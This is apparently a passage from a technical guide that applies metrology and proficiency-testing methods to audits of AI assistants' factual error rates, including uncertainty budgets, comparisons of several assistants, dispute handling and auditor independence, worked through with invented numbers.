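Using the unrounded concordance, the odds ratio is (0.80 × 0.447)/(0.553 × 0.20), or 3.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the choice of team made no difference. Here the choice matters, because the odds of agreement are about three times as high within a team as between teams. The ratio is very uncertain with so few runs, and Langton and colleagues provide a test of whether accordance and concordance really differ.

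Neither measure depends on which verdict is correct. If Team 4 missed the error in all five runs, its accordance would rise to 1.0 and the average to 0.90, even though its grading would be worse.

The probability-of-detection model, which Wehling and co-authors proposed for method validation in 2011, avoids this. It uses the share of runs that give a positive result, as in the last column. If Team 4 missed the error every time, the overall figure would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

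Because that share is an ordinary number, an organiser can also split its variance into within-team and between-team parts. Within teams, the variance of a single verdict averages 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.32. The four teams' probabilities have a variance of 0.143, and subtracting 0.10/5 for chance leaves 0.123 between teams, a standard deviation of 0.35. Adding the within-team and between-team variances gives 0.223, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.47. More than half of the variance in a single verdict on this answer therefore comes from differences between teams.

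Microbiologists plot the probability of detection against the amount of bacteria in the sample. The probability at zero bacteria is the false-alarm rate. An auditor round could similarly use answers that contain no error, a subtle error or an obvious one. The first group would measure each team's specificity, and the other two would measure its sensitivity to subtle and obvious errors. *A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection* (2012) also uses the spread between laboratories to predict the range of detection probabilities when others apply the method. With a spread as wide as the one in the table, that range would cover almost everything from 0 to 1, so a reader could assume very little about how a fifth team would perform.

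### Do auditors who agree measure what matters?

Eight audit teams could all score close to zero and still measure the wrong thing. For example, States United did not count missing candidates as errors when it calculated a 0% error rate for ChatGPT. Two auditors who count only false statements could agree on 0% even if the chatbot's answers omit some of the candidates on a voter's ballot.

Independent assigned values can answer the part of this objection that concerns shared mistakes. But an expert panel can confirm only that the teams applied the definition of an error correctly, not that the definition covers what harms or helps users. The food research company Campden BRI similarly says in its *Microbiology proficiency testing schemes factsheet* that interpreting a result correctly depends on having asked the right question.

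Proficiency testing was never meant to show whether a measurement predicts harm, in chemistry or any other field. A laboratory can measure lead perfectly without knowing how much lead is safe to drink. Doctors and toxicologists have to find that out, and they couldn't do it if laboratories disagreed about the concentrations. Auditors likewise need to agree before their error rates can be used to predict harm to users, though agreement alone is far from enough. In classical test theory, if two equally reliable auditors' error rates for a range of assistants have a correlation of 0.5 and their mistakes are independent, neither set of rates can have a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, with anything else, including harm to users.

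Researchers could test the rest directly by asking volunteers to find their own voting deadline with an assistant and recording how many end up with the wrong date. If 10% of 400 people using one assistant and 20% of 400 using another ended up with the wrong date, the gap would be four standard errors. An audit that ranked the two assistants in the opposite order would have a validity problem, even if its graders agreed closely.

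A harder version of the objection is that scoring could make audits less valid. ISO tells organisers not to score participants on an item if the experts can't reach a consensus and no other method gives a sound value. This is fair to the participants, but disputed answers are often the ones that leave out context or mislead without saying anything false. If the panel splits on 40 of 300 answers and the organiser drops them, the teams get scores only for the easier 260. Over several rounds, auditors might learn to concentrate on names and dates, where good scores are easy to get. ISO requires the report to record significant disagreement among the experts. An organiser of AI rounds should also publish the disputed answers with each expert's reasons, so that readers can see what the scores leave out.

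## An uncertainty budget for comparing two assistants

An audit team that scores well in a proficiency-testing round still has to decide whether a measured difference between two assistants is real, because chance or other sources of error could have produced it. An uncertainty budget lists every known source of uncertainty in the difference, estimates the size of each and combines them into a single figure.

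### The GUM method

The usual method comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Metrologists call it the GUM, after its subtitle, Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. The work began in the late 1970s, when the international bureau of weights and measures consulted 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they didn't agree on what it should be. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces the documents that now accompany the original.

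The method has five main steps:

1. Write a measurement model, which is an equation linking the result to everything that affects it.
2. List the sources of uncertainty in the model.
3. Express each one as a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier measurements, a calibration certificate or a manufacturer's specification.
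4. Multiply each standard uncertainty by the amount the result changes when that input changes by one unit. Square the products, add them and take the square root. Sources that vary together need an extra term.
5. Multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get an expanded uncertainty. The result plus or minus this figure should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

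*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes the budget as the spreadsheet version of this procedure, with one row for each significant source.

Types A and B describe how the evaluator estimated an uncertainty, not whether the error is random or systematic. A standard deviation estimated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, so a Type B estimate based on a good specification can be more informative than a Type A estimate from a short series of measurements.

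### The audit and its measurement model

The following audit and all its numbers are invented. An auditor puts the same 200 questions to assistants F and G, five times each, over four days. G has the higher error rate. The auditor used the vendors' APIs but wants to know about the consumer apps, so the measurand is the difference between the two apps' error rates on questions like these during the month of the audit. The model is

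gap = measured gap + day effect + route effect

The best estimate of both effects is zero. They are in the model because their true values may not be.

### Paired comparison

The choice of questions and the randomness of the answers both affect the measured gap. Using the between-question variance *b* = 0.08 and within-question variance *w* = 0.0475 from the earlier examples, with *K* = 5 runs of *Q* = 200 questions, its variance is

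2 × (*b*(1 − *r*) + *w*/*K*)/*Q*

where *r* is the correlation between the two assistants' chances of error across the questions. Questions that are hard for F tend to be hard for G too, so suppose *r* is 0.6. The variance is then 2 × (0.032 + 0.0095)/200, and its square root is 2.0 percentage points.

If the auditor had given each assistant its own random 200 questions, *r* would be zero and the standard uncertainty would rise to 3.0 points, because one assistant might have drawn a harder set. Getting back to 2.0 points would take about 430 questions per assistant.

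An auditor doesn't need to estimate *r* to get this benefit. Miller recommends working with the difference on each question. If F is wrong in one run out of five and G in three, the difference is 0.4. Dividing the standard deviation of all 200 differences, about 0.29 in this example, by √200 gives the same 2.0 points. This assumes the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score.

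Pairing removes only the effect of difficulty that the assistants share, so repeated runs matter more in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many runs. In the invented audit, a single run per question would give a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points instead of 2.0.

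*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used one recorded answer per question from six small open models. Pairing reduced the standard error of the gap between two models only from about 1.6 points to 1.3, or by about a fifth. The invented audit would get a similar reduction with single runs.

### Day-to-day variation

On a particular day, an assistant may do slightly worse on all questions, perhaps because a search service is slow. Running each question five times that day wouldn't reveal this.

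Suppose the auditor has a month of results on 100 anchor questions, and each assistant's daily error rate has a standard deviation of 2.65 points. Random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2.18 points, which leaves √(2.65² − 2.18²), or 1.5 points, from other sources. Without this subtraction, the auditor would count the run-to-run variation twice, which JCGM warns against.

Averaging over four days halves the 1.5 points to 0.75, so the difference between two assistants has an uncertainty of 0.75 × √2, or about 1.1 points. This assumes that the two assistants' scores vary independently from day to day. If the same news event misleads both, part of the effect cancels and the uncertainty is smaller.

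The month of anchor results gives a standard deviation from 30 observations, which is uncertain by about 13%, compared with 42% for one from the four audit days alone.

### The access route

The auditor has not measured how using the apps would have changed the gap, so this effect needs a Type B evaluation. Suppose earlier comparisons of apps and APIs, together with the vendors' documentation, suggest that the effect is at most 3 points in either direction.

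JCGM gives the example of a handbook that lists copper's thermal expansion as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error of no more than 0.40. Without further information, an evaluator can treat every value within that range as equally likely. The standard deviation is then the maximum error divided by √3, which is 0.23 for copper and 1.7 points for the access route, where the maximum error is 3 points.

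### The completed budget

Percentage points are the unit throughout, and the variance column holds the square of the standard uncertainty:

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 200 shared questions | A | 1.79 | 3.20 | 39% |
| Randomness over five runs | A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 11% |
| Day-to-day variation over four days | A | 1.06 | 1.13 | 14% |
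| Access route, at most ±3 | B | 1.73 | 3.00 | 36% |
| Combined | | 2.9 | 8.28 | 100% |
| Expanded (coverage factor 2) | | 5.8 | | |

If the measured gap is 5 points, the range is −0.8 to 10.8. The auditor hasn't established that G is less reliable than F, although that is more likely than not. If the gap is 8 points, the range is 2.2 to 13.8, and the auditor has established the difference.

An auditor who included only the first two rows would calculate an expanded uncertainty of 4.1 points and would report the 5-point gap as a finding.

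### Which terms more questions reduce

Only the first two rows shrink when the auditor adds questions. The effect of changing one part of the design at a time is:

| Design | Expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.8 points |
| Separate questions for each assistant | 7.2 points |
| One run of each question instead of five | 6.9 points |
| Eight days instead of four | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 questions instead of 200 | 4.3 points |
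| Testing through the apps, with the same 200 questions | 4.6 points |

Even with unlimited questions, the expanded uncertainty would stay above 4 points. Testing through the apps reduces it about as much as increasing the number of questions from 200 to 720, and is probably much cheaper if each question needs an expert's reference answer.

An incomplete budget is particularly misleading in a large audit. With 2,000 questions, the first two rows alone would give an expanded uncertainty of 1.3 points, less than a third of the full figure. In Messing's simulations, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the omitted effects of prompts and graders stayed the same size.

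### Correcting for grading errors

The figures in the budget describe the gap as graded, before any correction for grading error. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both assistants, the correction divides the gap by 0.85, which raises it from 5 points to 5.9. The uncertainty grows in proportion, from 5.8 to 6.8 points, so the correction does not strengthen the evidence for a gap.

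Estimating those two rates from 200 expert-graded answers, as in the earlier example, adds very little uncertainty to the comparison if the auditor uses the same estimates for both assistants, because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both assistants' error rates by almost the same amount.

With separate calibration for each assistant, mistakes in the two estimates no longer cancel. With 200 expert-graded answers per assistant, they contribute a standard uncertainty of about 2.7 points, more than any row in the budget. If both sets happen to give the same 0.90 and 0.95, the results are:

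| Measured gap | No correction | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.0 ± 5.8 | 5.9 ± 6.8 | 5.9 ± 8.7 |
| 8 points | 8.0 ± 5.8 | 9.4 ± 6.9 | 9.4 ± 8.8 |

After separate calibration, the 8-point gap is still distinguishable from zero, but barely. JCGM expects evaluators to correct for known systematic effects that matter and to include the uncertainty of the correction, even though skipping it here would give a clearer result.

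### Errors in the reference answers

F and G share an answer key, so errors in the key mostly cancel in the difference between their scores. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the grader marks both assistants wrong on all of those questions, a true gap of 5 points shrinks only to 4.85.

The gap can move further, by up to 3 points, if one assistant matches errors in the answer key more often than the other. A bound of ±1 might be more realistic, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.6 and leaves the combined figure at 2.9. Adding questions from the same source wouldn't shrink this term either, because they would have the same share of wrong keys.

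The auditor can often replace the guess with data by having an expert recheck the answer key for every question on which the grader marked either assistant wrong in any run. Errors left in the key cannot affect the gap between the assistants, because both matched the key in every run on the remaining questions, and correcting it would change their verdicts in the same way.

### Comparing seven assistants

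Seven assistants make 21 pairs. If all seven had the same true error rate, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false difference about 44% of the time. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, which make six pairs, this happened 19% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, the coverage factor rises from 2 to about 3.04, and the gap needed for significance rises from 5.8 to 8.7 points. The 8-point gap between F and G is significant if the auditor planned that one comparison in advance, but not if the auditor picked it out of 21 afterwards. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the clearest difference at 5%/21, the next at 5%/20 and so on, and stops at the first difference that isn't significant.

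The choice also affects results on real data. The six models that Mandujano Reyes compared spanned only 5.3 points. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

A league table doesn't show these uncertainties. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) explain in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* how to replace each place with a range of ranks. An assistant's best possible rank is one plus the number of assistants established as better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of assistants minus the number established as worse.

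For seven more invented assistants, with the same uncertainty for every pair and a required gap of 8.7 points:

| Assistant | Error rate | Place in a league table | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 9% | 2 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 12% | 3 | 1–6 |
| 4 | 15% | 4 | 1–6 |
| 5 | 17% | 5 | 2–7 |
| 6 | 20% | 6 | 3–7 |
| 7 | 25% | 7 | 5–7 |

The audit established that Assistant 1 is better than Assistants 5, 6 and 7, so its worst possible rank is 7 − 3, or 4. The audit settled seven of the 21 pairs, and any of the first four assistants could be the best. Holm's method gives the same rank ranges here.

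These ranges are designed to be right for all seven assistants at once. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes such simultaneous ranges from marginal ones, which cover a single model chosen in advance. A customer interested only in Assistant 1 needs six comparisons rather than 21. The required gap then falls to 7.6 points, which is enough to establish that Assistant 4 is worse than Assistant 1 and narrows Assistant 1's range to 1–3. But an auditor who publishes seven of these narrower ranges together can't claim 95% confidence in the whole table.

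The ranges also depend on what the auditor wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on 57 subjects of the MMLU test, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all possible subjects, many ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. An auditor who tests ten topics but wants to describe reliability in general should calculate uncertainty from the differences between topics, even if the audit has thousands of questions.

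They also suggest an indifference margin, a gap too small to matter. If users don't care about a 2-point gap, the auditor can require the whole range to lie above 2 instead of above zero. The planned comparison of F and G would narrowly pass, because the range for an 8-point gap starts at 2.2.

### Published budgets for AI evaluation

Nobody seems to have published a full budget of this kind for an audit of AI assistants. Messing's "Total Evaluation Error" comes closest. In one application, three AI graders judged whether 141 replies to hazardous prompts were safe. Disagreement between the graders about particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. Using three prompt wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

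An auditor of factual reliability shouldn't copy these shares. Graders probably disagree less about dates than about safety, and the 44% becomes 87% under another statistical model that Messing tried. The framework also estimates its terms from repeated data, so it has no row for, say, an untested access route.

Other publications cover parts of the problem:

- *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching, separates two sources. With 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance.
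- Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full version of NIST's analysis of 22 models, also break the variance into parts.
- *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, comes with a register of things that could go wrong, such as graders making more errors on some systems than on others. The register doesn't give their sizes.
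- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template in which evaluators state which sources of uncertainty they considered, which they excluded and why.

*Reality Check* (2025) argued that AI evaluation could use metrology to combine random and systematic error. NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot combined model tests, deliberate attacks and field tests, and NIST's report on the pilot still listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as an area under development.

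### Do bounded guesses give false precision?

A statistician might object to the access-route row because its 1.7 points come from someone's opinion that the effect is no larger than 3, while the 2.0 points for questions and runs come from 2,000 graded answers. Once the auditor combines them, readers see a single figure of 5.8 and may assume it rests entirely on data. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that sample frequencies can't express a lack of knowledge, and discusses subjective probabilities and ranges of probabilities as alternatives.

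JCGM's approach treats probability as a degree of belief, which allows the two kinds of information to be combined in one sum. Leaving out the row amounts to guessing that the route effect is exactly zero, which is a much bolder guess than ±3. The expanded uncertainty would then fall to 4.6 points, and the 5-point gap would appear to be established.

Because the bound has its own row, readers who disagree with it can substitute their own. The 5-point gap would be established only if the bound were below about ±1.7 points, and the 8-point gap would remain established unless the bound exceeded about ±5.7. Readers who distrust the equal-likelihood assumption can keep the bound separate and take the worst case. If the route exaggerated the gap by the full 3 points, a measured gap of 8 would become 5 ± 4.6, an interval still above zero, and a measured gap of 5 would become 2 ± 4.6, which includes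 zero.

The objection is stronger when the result depends on the guess. An auditor who chooses the bound after seeing the gap can make almost any difference appear or disappear, so the auditor should record the bound and the reasons for it before asking the first question. If the conclusion still depends on the bound, the auditor should spend the remaining money on measuring the route effect rather than on more questions.

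## Running a cross-vendor audit scheme

A scheme for comparing vendors needs both kinds of round. An auditor round shows which teams grade well enough, and those teams then test the assistants. The invented example below compares four assistants on questions about government services in England.

### Preparing the round

The organiser first writes down the measurand. Here it is the share of answers containing a factual error, on questions that adults in England ask about government services, through each assistant's free app at its default settings, from 1 to 14 March 2027. The protocol also specifies how to count refusals, which assistants the organiser will compare and how it will combine the uncertainties. The organiser keeps the questions secret but publishes the protocol before collecting any answers, so that nobody can adjust the definition after seeing the results.

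Without access to vendors' logs, the organiser could ask 1,000 adults to donate the questions they put to any assistant over a month. It would remove personal details but keep typing errors, then draw 400 questions at random. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people will hold back embarrassing questions, so the organiser should compare the mix of topics with that in another source, such as calls to advice lines.

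Two researchers then independently find the correct answer to each question and issue a dated certificate for it. Meanwhile, teams that want to be graders grade saved answers from all four assistants in an auditor round. The organiser admits only teams whose scores fall within limits it set in advance and whose false-alarm rates are similar for every assistant.

### Collecting and grading the answers

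Testers put each question to each assistant three times, which makes 4,800 runs in 14 days. If they tested one assistant in the first week and another in the second, a change in benefit rules could look like a difference between products. A computer therefore picks three random days for each question, and on each of those days testers put it to all four assistants within the same hour, in random order. Every tester works with all four assistants. Testers start a new session each time and switch memory off, which the protocol has to mention because it departs from the default.

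For each run, the testers save the complete reply, the time and place, the app version, the subscription tier and any model name on the screen. A script then removes the assistants' names and shuffles the replies.

A panel of AI models grades all 4,800 replies. Two experts, who can't see the panel's verdicts, also grade one randomly chosen reply to each question from each assistant, or 1,600 replies in total. The organiser uses the experts' verdicts to correct for the panel's grading errors, separately for each assistant.

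With the variances from the earlier budget, and model graders with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the uncertainty of the gap between two assistants would be roughly:

| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Choice of 400 questions, with three runs of each | 1.5 points |
| Day-to-day variation over 14 days | 0.6 points |
| Correction of the model graders | 1.4 points |
| Combined | 2.1 points |
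| Expanded (coverage factor 2) | 4.3 points |

The budget has no row for the access route because the testers used the apps. Four assistants make six pairs, so after a Bonferroni correction, the gap between two assistants would have to exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant.

### Disputes, publication and retirement

Before publishing the results, the organiser gives the vendors a chance to object. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for examining leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In this round, each of the four vendors would receive the questions, the reference answers and the verdicts on its own assistant at the same time, and have ten working days to send evidence. Objections would be decided by an expert who took no part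 in the original grading and doesn't know which vendor objected. Any correction to a reference answer would apply to all four assistants.

Some vendors will put more effort than others into challenging expert verdicts. If one vendor's staff get 12 of its 400 verdicts overturned, its error rate on those answers falls by 3 percentage points, while similar mistakes against a smaller rival go uncorrected. At error rates around 15%, the experts would have marked only about 240 answers wrong across all four assistants, so the organiser can recheck every one, whether or not a vendor complains. It should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct.

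The organiser then publishes the replies, verdicts, certificates, uncertainty budget and rejected objections. The vendors have seen these questions, so the organiser excludes them from future headline scores.

### What ISO/IEC 17043 requires of an organiser

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the second edition of ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for organisers of proficiency testing. They are harder to apply when the companies under test never enrolled:

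| Requirement | In a laboratory scheme | With AI vendors who never enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Qualified staff, and measurements that meet the standard for testing laboratories | Subject experts and a statistician, with an estimate of how often the experts are wrong |
| Impartiality | No commercial or financial pressure on the results | Disclosure of vendors' money and free credits, and of any vendor's model that grades answers |
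| Confidentiality | Secret identities, unless a participant waives this | Public names, but protection for what a vendor reveals in confidence |
| Prevention of collusion | Laboratories don't share results | Vendors don't get the questions early, and grading teams don't share verdicts |
| Complaints and appeals | A laboratory can challenge its evaluation | Vendors have the same right without a contract |

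The confidentiality requirement in the table looks like a serious obstacle, since the public wants to know which assistant gets facts wrong. Hiding the names wouldn't work. ISO/IEC allows confidential information to be published for academic purposes only if nobody can identify the participants, even by inference, and anyone could put the published questions to four well-known assistants and guess which was which.

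ISO/IEC 17043 defines a participant as a person or organisation that undertakes activities in the scheme and submits its results for evaluation. A vendor that never enrolled submits nothing, so it isn't a participant. Grading teams are participants, and a file of saved answers counts as a test item because the definition of that term includes data sets. The organiser could therefore seek accreditation for the auditor round and describe the assistant round as product testing by qualified teams, but it shouldn't claim that the whole scheme conforms to the standard.

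Grading teams that publish error rates should waive confidentiality for their own results in the auditor round. Otherwise, a team could score badly and keep publishing league tables without its readers knowing about the score.

### Preventing collusion

*Collusion* here means secret cooperation to deceive. *Collusion or falsification of results in PT* explains that pressure to do well can tempt laboratories to compare results or falsify data, and that ISO/IEC 17043 makes organisers responsible for discouraging this. Eurachem's *Collusion and Falsification in PT* lists several forms, including collusion between laboratories in the same group and between a participant and the organiser. A close equivalent of the latter would be a vendor obtaining the questions from a member of the organiser's staff.

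An organiser can catch copying between grading teams by preparing two versions of each of 20 saved answers, one with an error and one without. Some teams receive the versions with errors, and the others receive the clean ones. A team with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about one of the 20 clean versions. If it flags 18, it probably copied its verdicts from a team that received the versions with errors. These 20 answers shouldn't count towards the scores, because the teams didn't receive identical items.

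SADCAS's *Technical Requirements ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2024), a checklist from a southern African accreditation body, requires a policy that stops participants gaining an advantage from early disclosure. So in an auditor round, no team should see the expert verdicts until every team has submitted its own.

### Notice or covert testing

A laboratory in a proficiency test usually knows which bottle is the test sample and may handle it with special care. An AI vendor that knew the audit's dates and accounts could likewise give those accounts a stronger model. Covert testing avoids this, but the vendor then can't supply information such as the exact model version.

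As a compromise, the organiser can publish the protocol and the season well in advance but keep the dates, accounts and questions secret. After the last run, the organiser can ask each vendor which versions were live on which days. If a vendor offers special test accounts, the organiser can send 1,000 runs through them and 1,000 through ordinary ones. The standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, as in the earlier comparison of an app with an API, so special treatment that raised scores by 3 or 4 points would probably be detectable.

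Testing without the vendor's consent seems reasonable, since these products are sold to the public and the testers use them as customers do. But a vendor's terms of use may restrict automated queries. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) warn that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage such research, as some social media companies did. They want legislators to create a safe harbour that legally protects researchers who audit AI. Brundage and colleagues would grant one only to auditors who follow established best practices. Publishing the protocol in advance would help an organiser show that it had followed them.

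### Patched questions and parallel sets

Vendors may fix only the questions they have seen, as Microsoft may have done with Bing after the NPR test. Secret questions offer some protection, but vendors can't dispute a verdict on a question they haven't seen. The organiser can meet both needs with a parallel set. It certifies 200 extra questions from the same random draw, tests them in the same two weeks and has independent experts review the verdicts instead of the vendors. In the next round, it repeats these 200 together with 200 of the questions that the vendors saw. One assistant's results might be:

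| | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions the vendor saw | 20% wrong | 8% wrong | −12 points |
| 200 held-back questions | 20% wrong | 15% wrong | −5 points |

The assistant appears to have improved by about 5 points in general, with another 7 points coming from fixes to questions the vendor knew about. If the change on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3, each average change has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.0 points. The extra 7 points are 2.3 times that standard error, which is fairly good evidence of patching.

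The held-back questions aren't perfectly secret, because they have passed through the vendor's servers. A vendor that identified the test accounts could find the questions in its logs, so the organiser should replace them every few rounds.

Some patching is legitimate. If an assistant gave the old deadline for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona, its vendor ought to correct it. To see how far a correction reaches, the organiser can ask the original question, a reworded version and the same question about other states. If the assistant gets only the original right, the correction covers only that test item. If it also gets the reworded version right, the correction helps users in Arizona, and if it gets other states right too, the vendor has probably fixed the underlying problem. OpenAI's use of voting data from Democracy Works would be a fix of this last kind if the data are accurate.

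### Equal settings or defaults

Vendors may complain that a comparison is unfair if one assistant searches the web by default and another doesn't. Suppose both get 12% of answers wrong with search on, but the second gets 20% wrong with it off. Testing both with search on gives a tie, which is useful to a developer choosing a model. Testing both at their default settings gives an 8-point gap, which describes what most users get.

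A consumer audit should use the default settings for its main result. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, not just the model. They argue that tests of single components can't detect failures that arise when the components interact, and cite a finding that 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one, so there is little practical experience with these audits.

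Settings are rarely equivalent across vendors. For example, two vendors' "high" reasoning settings can allow very different amounts of computation. To explain a gap between two assistants' scores, an organiser can rerun 100 questions with search switched on for both and report the results separately.

### Who pays

People's time would account for most of the cost. With invented but plausible times:

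| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Certifying 400 questions, at 3 hours each | 1,200 |
| Submitting 4,800 questions by hand, at 3 minutes each | 240 |
| Grading 1,600 answers twice, at 15 minutes each | 800 |
| Deciding 100 disputes, at 2 hours each | 200 |
| Total | 2,440 |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $146,000, excluding the auditor round and the parallel set. 4,800 API answers would cost $840, even at the 17.5 cents ISD paid for each GPT-5.5 answer.

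Vendors could easily afford this, but an organiser that depends on their fees has a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In one such model, vendors would pay into a common fund in proportion to their market share, and an independent board would use the fund to appoint the organiser. A vendor that disliked its results could leave the fund but couldn't replace the organiser. Foundations and governments can pay too, although a government may have its own interest in how assistants answer questions about its services.

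### The case for continuous monitoring

A two-week round can't show what an assistant told people in the other 50 weeks of the year. Metaxa and Engler therefore want systems that put the same questions to assistants every day or week and save the answers. They give as reasons that assistants change often, their answers disappear, vendors embed the models in larger products, and answers depend on the user. The disappearance of answers is the strongest argument for permanent monitoring, because researchers who suspect in December that a chatbot misled voters in October can't go back to October to question it.

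Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, checks hundreds of topics weekly. It recorded an apparent rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, and the rate returned to normal a week later. The two researchers acknowledge that such data can't prove a causal link. A one-week jump could also be chance. Checking 300 topics weekly produces 15,600 results a year, and about 42 would fall more than three standard deviations from the mean even if nothing had changed. A monitoring project should therefore repeat the test immediately after a surprising result, before looking for a political explanation.

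They also recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. This makes sense for tracking refusals on one topic, because a 50% refusal rate still has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 runs. The earlier formulas show that an average error rate over many questions is better estimated with more questions and fewer repeats. At ISD's price for GPT-5.5, asking 200 questions 20 times a week would cost about $36,000 a year for one assistant, while asking 100 anchor questions once a day would cost about $6,400. An organiser of factual audits could use the cheaper design between rounds and start a new round when the anchor results change.

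### Audit cards

Even a careful audit can mislead if its report leaves out context. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of disclosures: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. The list is fixed because companies under evaluation have an incentive to influence what a report includes.

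Twenty reports on advanced AI models were scored on how much they disclosed about their audits, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but 0.35 for the auditors' access and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid, which 17 of the reports didn't mention at all. Many of the reports came from the developers, so readers could guess who had paid, but not whether the staff who ran the tests had any independence.

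The scores measure only disclosure. A report that openly explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. An audit card therefore can't replace an auditor round, but it costs almost nothing. The organiser in the example could add a card to its protocol and state on it what would make the results obsolete, such as a new default model.

### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to see far more than any customer can, and argue that publishing more documents won't be enough because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

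The proposal describes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. The proposal mostly concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and stolen models, but it also covers harm from unreliable answers. For factual audits, inside access would be useful mainly for settling questions that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether the app and the API run the same model. Auditors would still need outside tests, because a voter's experience depends on what the app displays.

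Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds. In the example, the organiser would mark an assistant's error rate as out of date on the day its vendor changed the default model, even if the next round was months away.

### Grading auditors by independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence without detection. The lowest of the three becomes the overall grade, which replaces the usual description of an auditor as either independent or not. They designed the method for AI agents, but it also suits audits that use AI graders.

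The second question is the least familiar. If an assistant and its grader each miss 10% of errors of some kind and do so independently, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Adding more graders from the same family helps little. The effective number of independent graders among *n* is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two.

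A non-profit with no vendor funding could therefore get a top grade for control and for evidence, but an overall grade of 0 if the assistant's own model did all the grading. That seems too harsh for factual audits with good reference answers, where the grader compares two texts and relies less on its own knowledge. An overall grade of 0 also hides the difference between this audit and one that fails on all three questions, so the auditor should publish all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure depends on two values that they chose rather than measured. They also warn that a badly designed audit is irrelevant even if it gets a high grade.

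### What happened with a standard for DNA software

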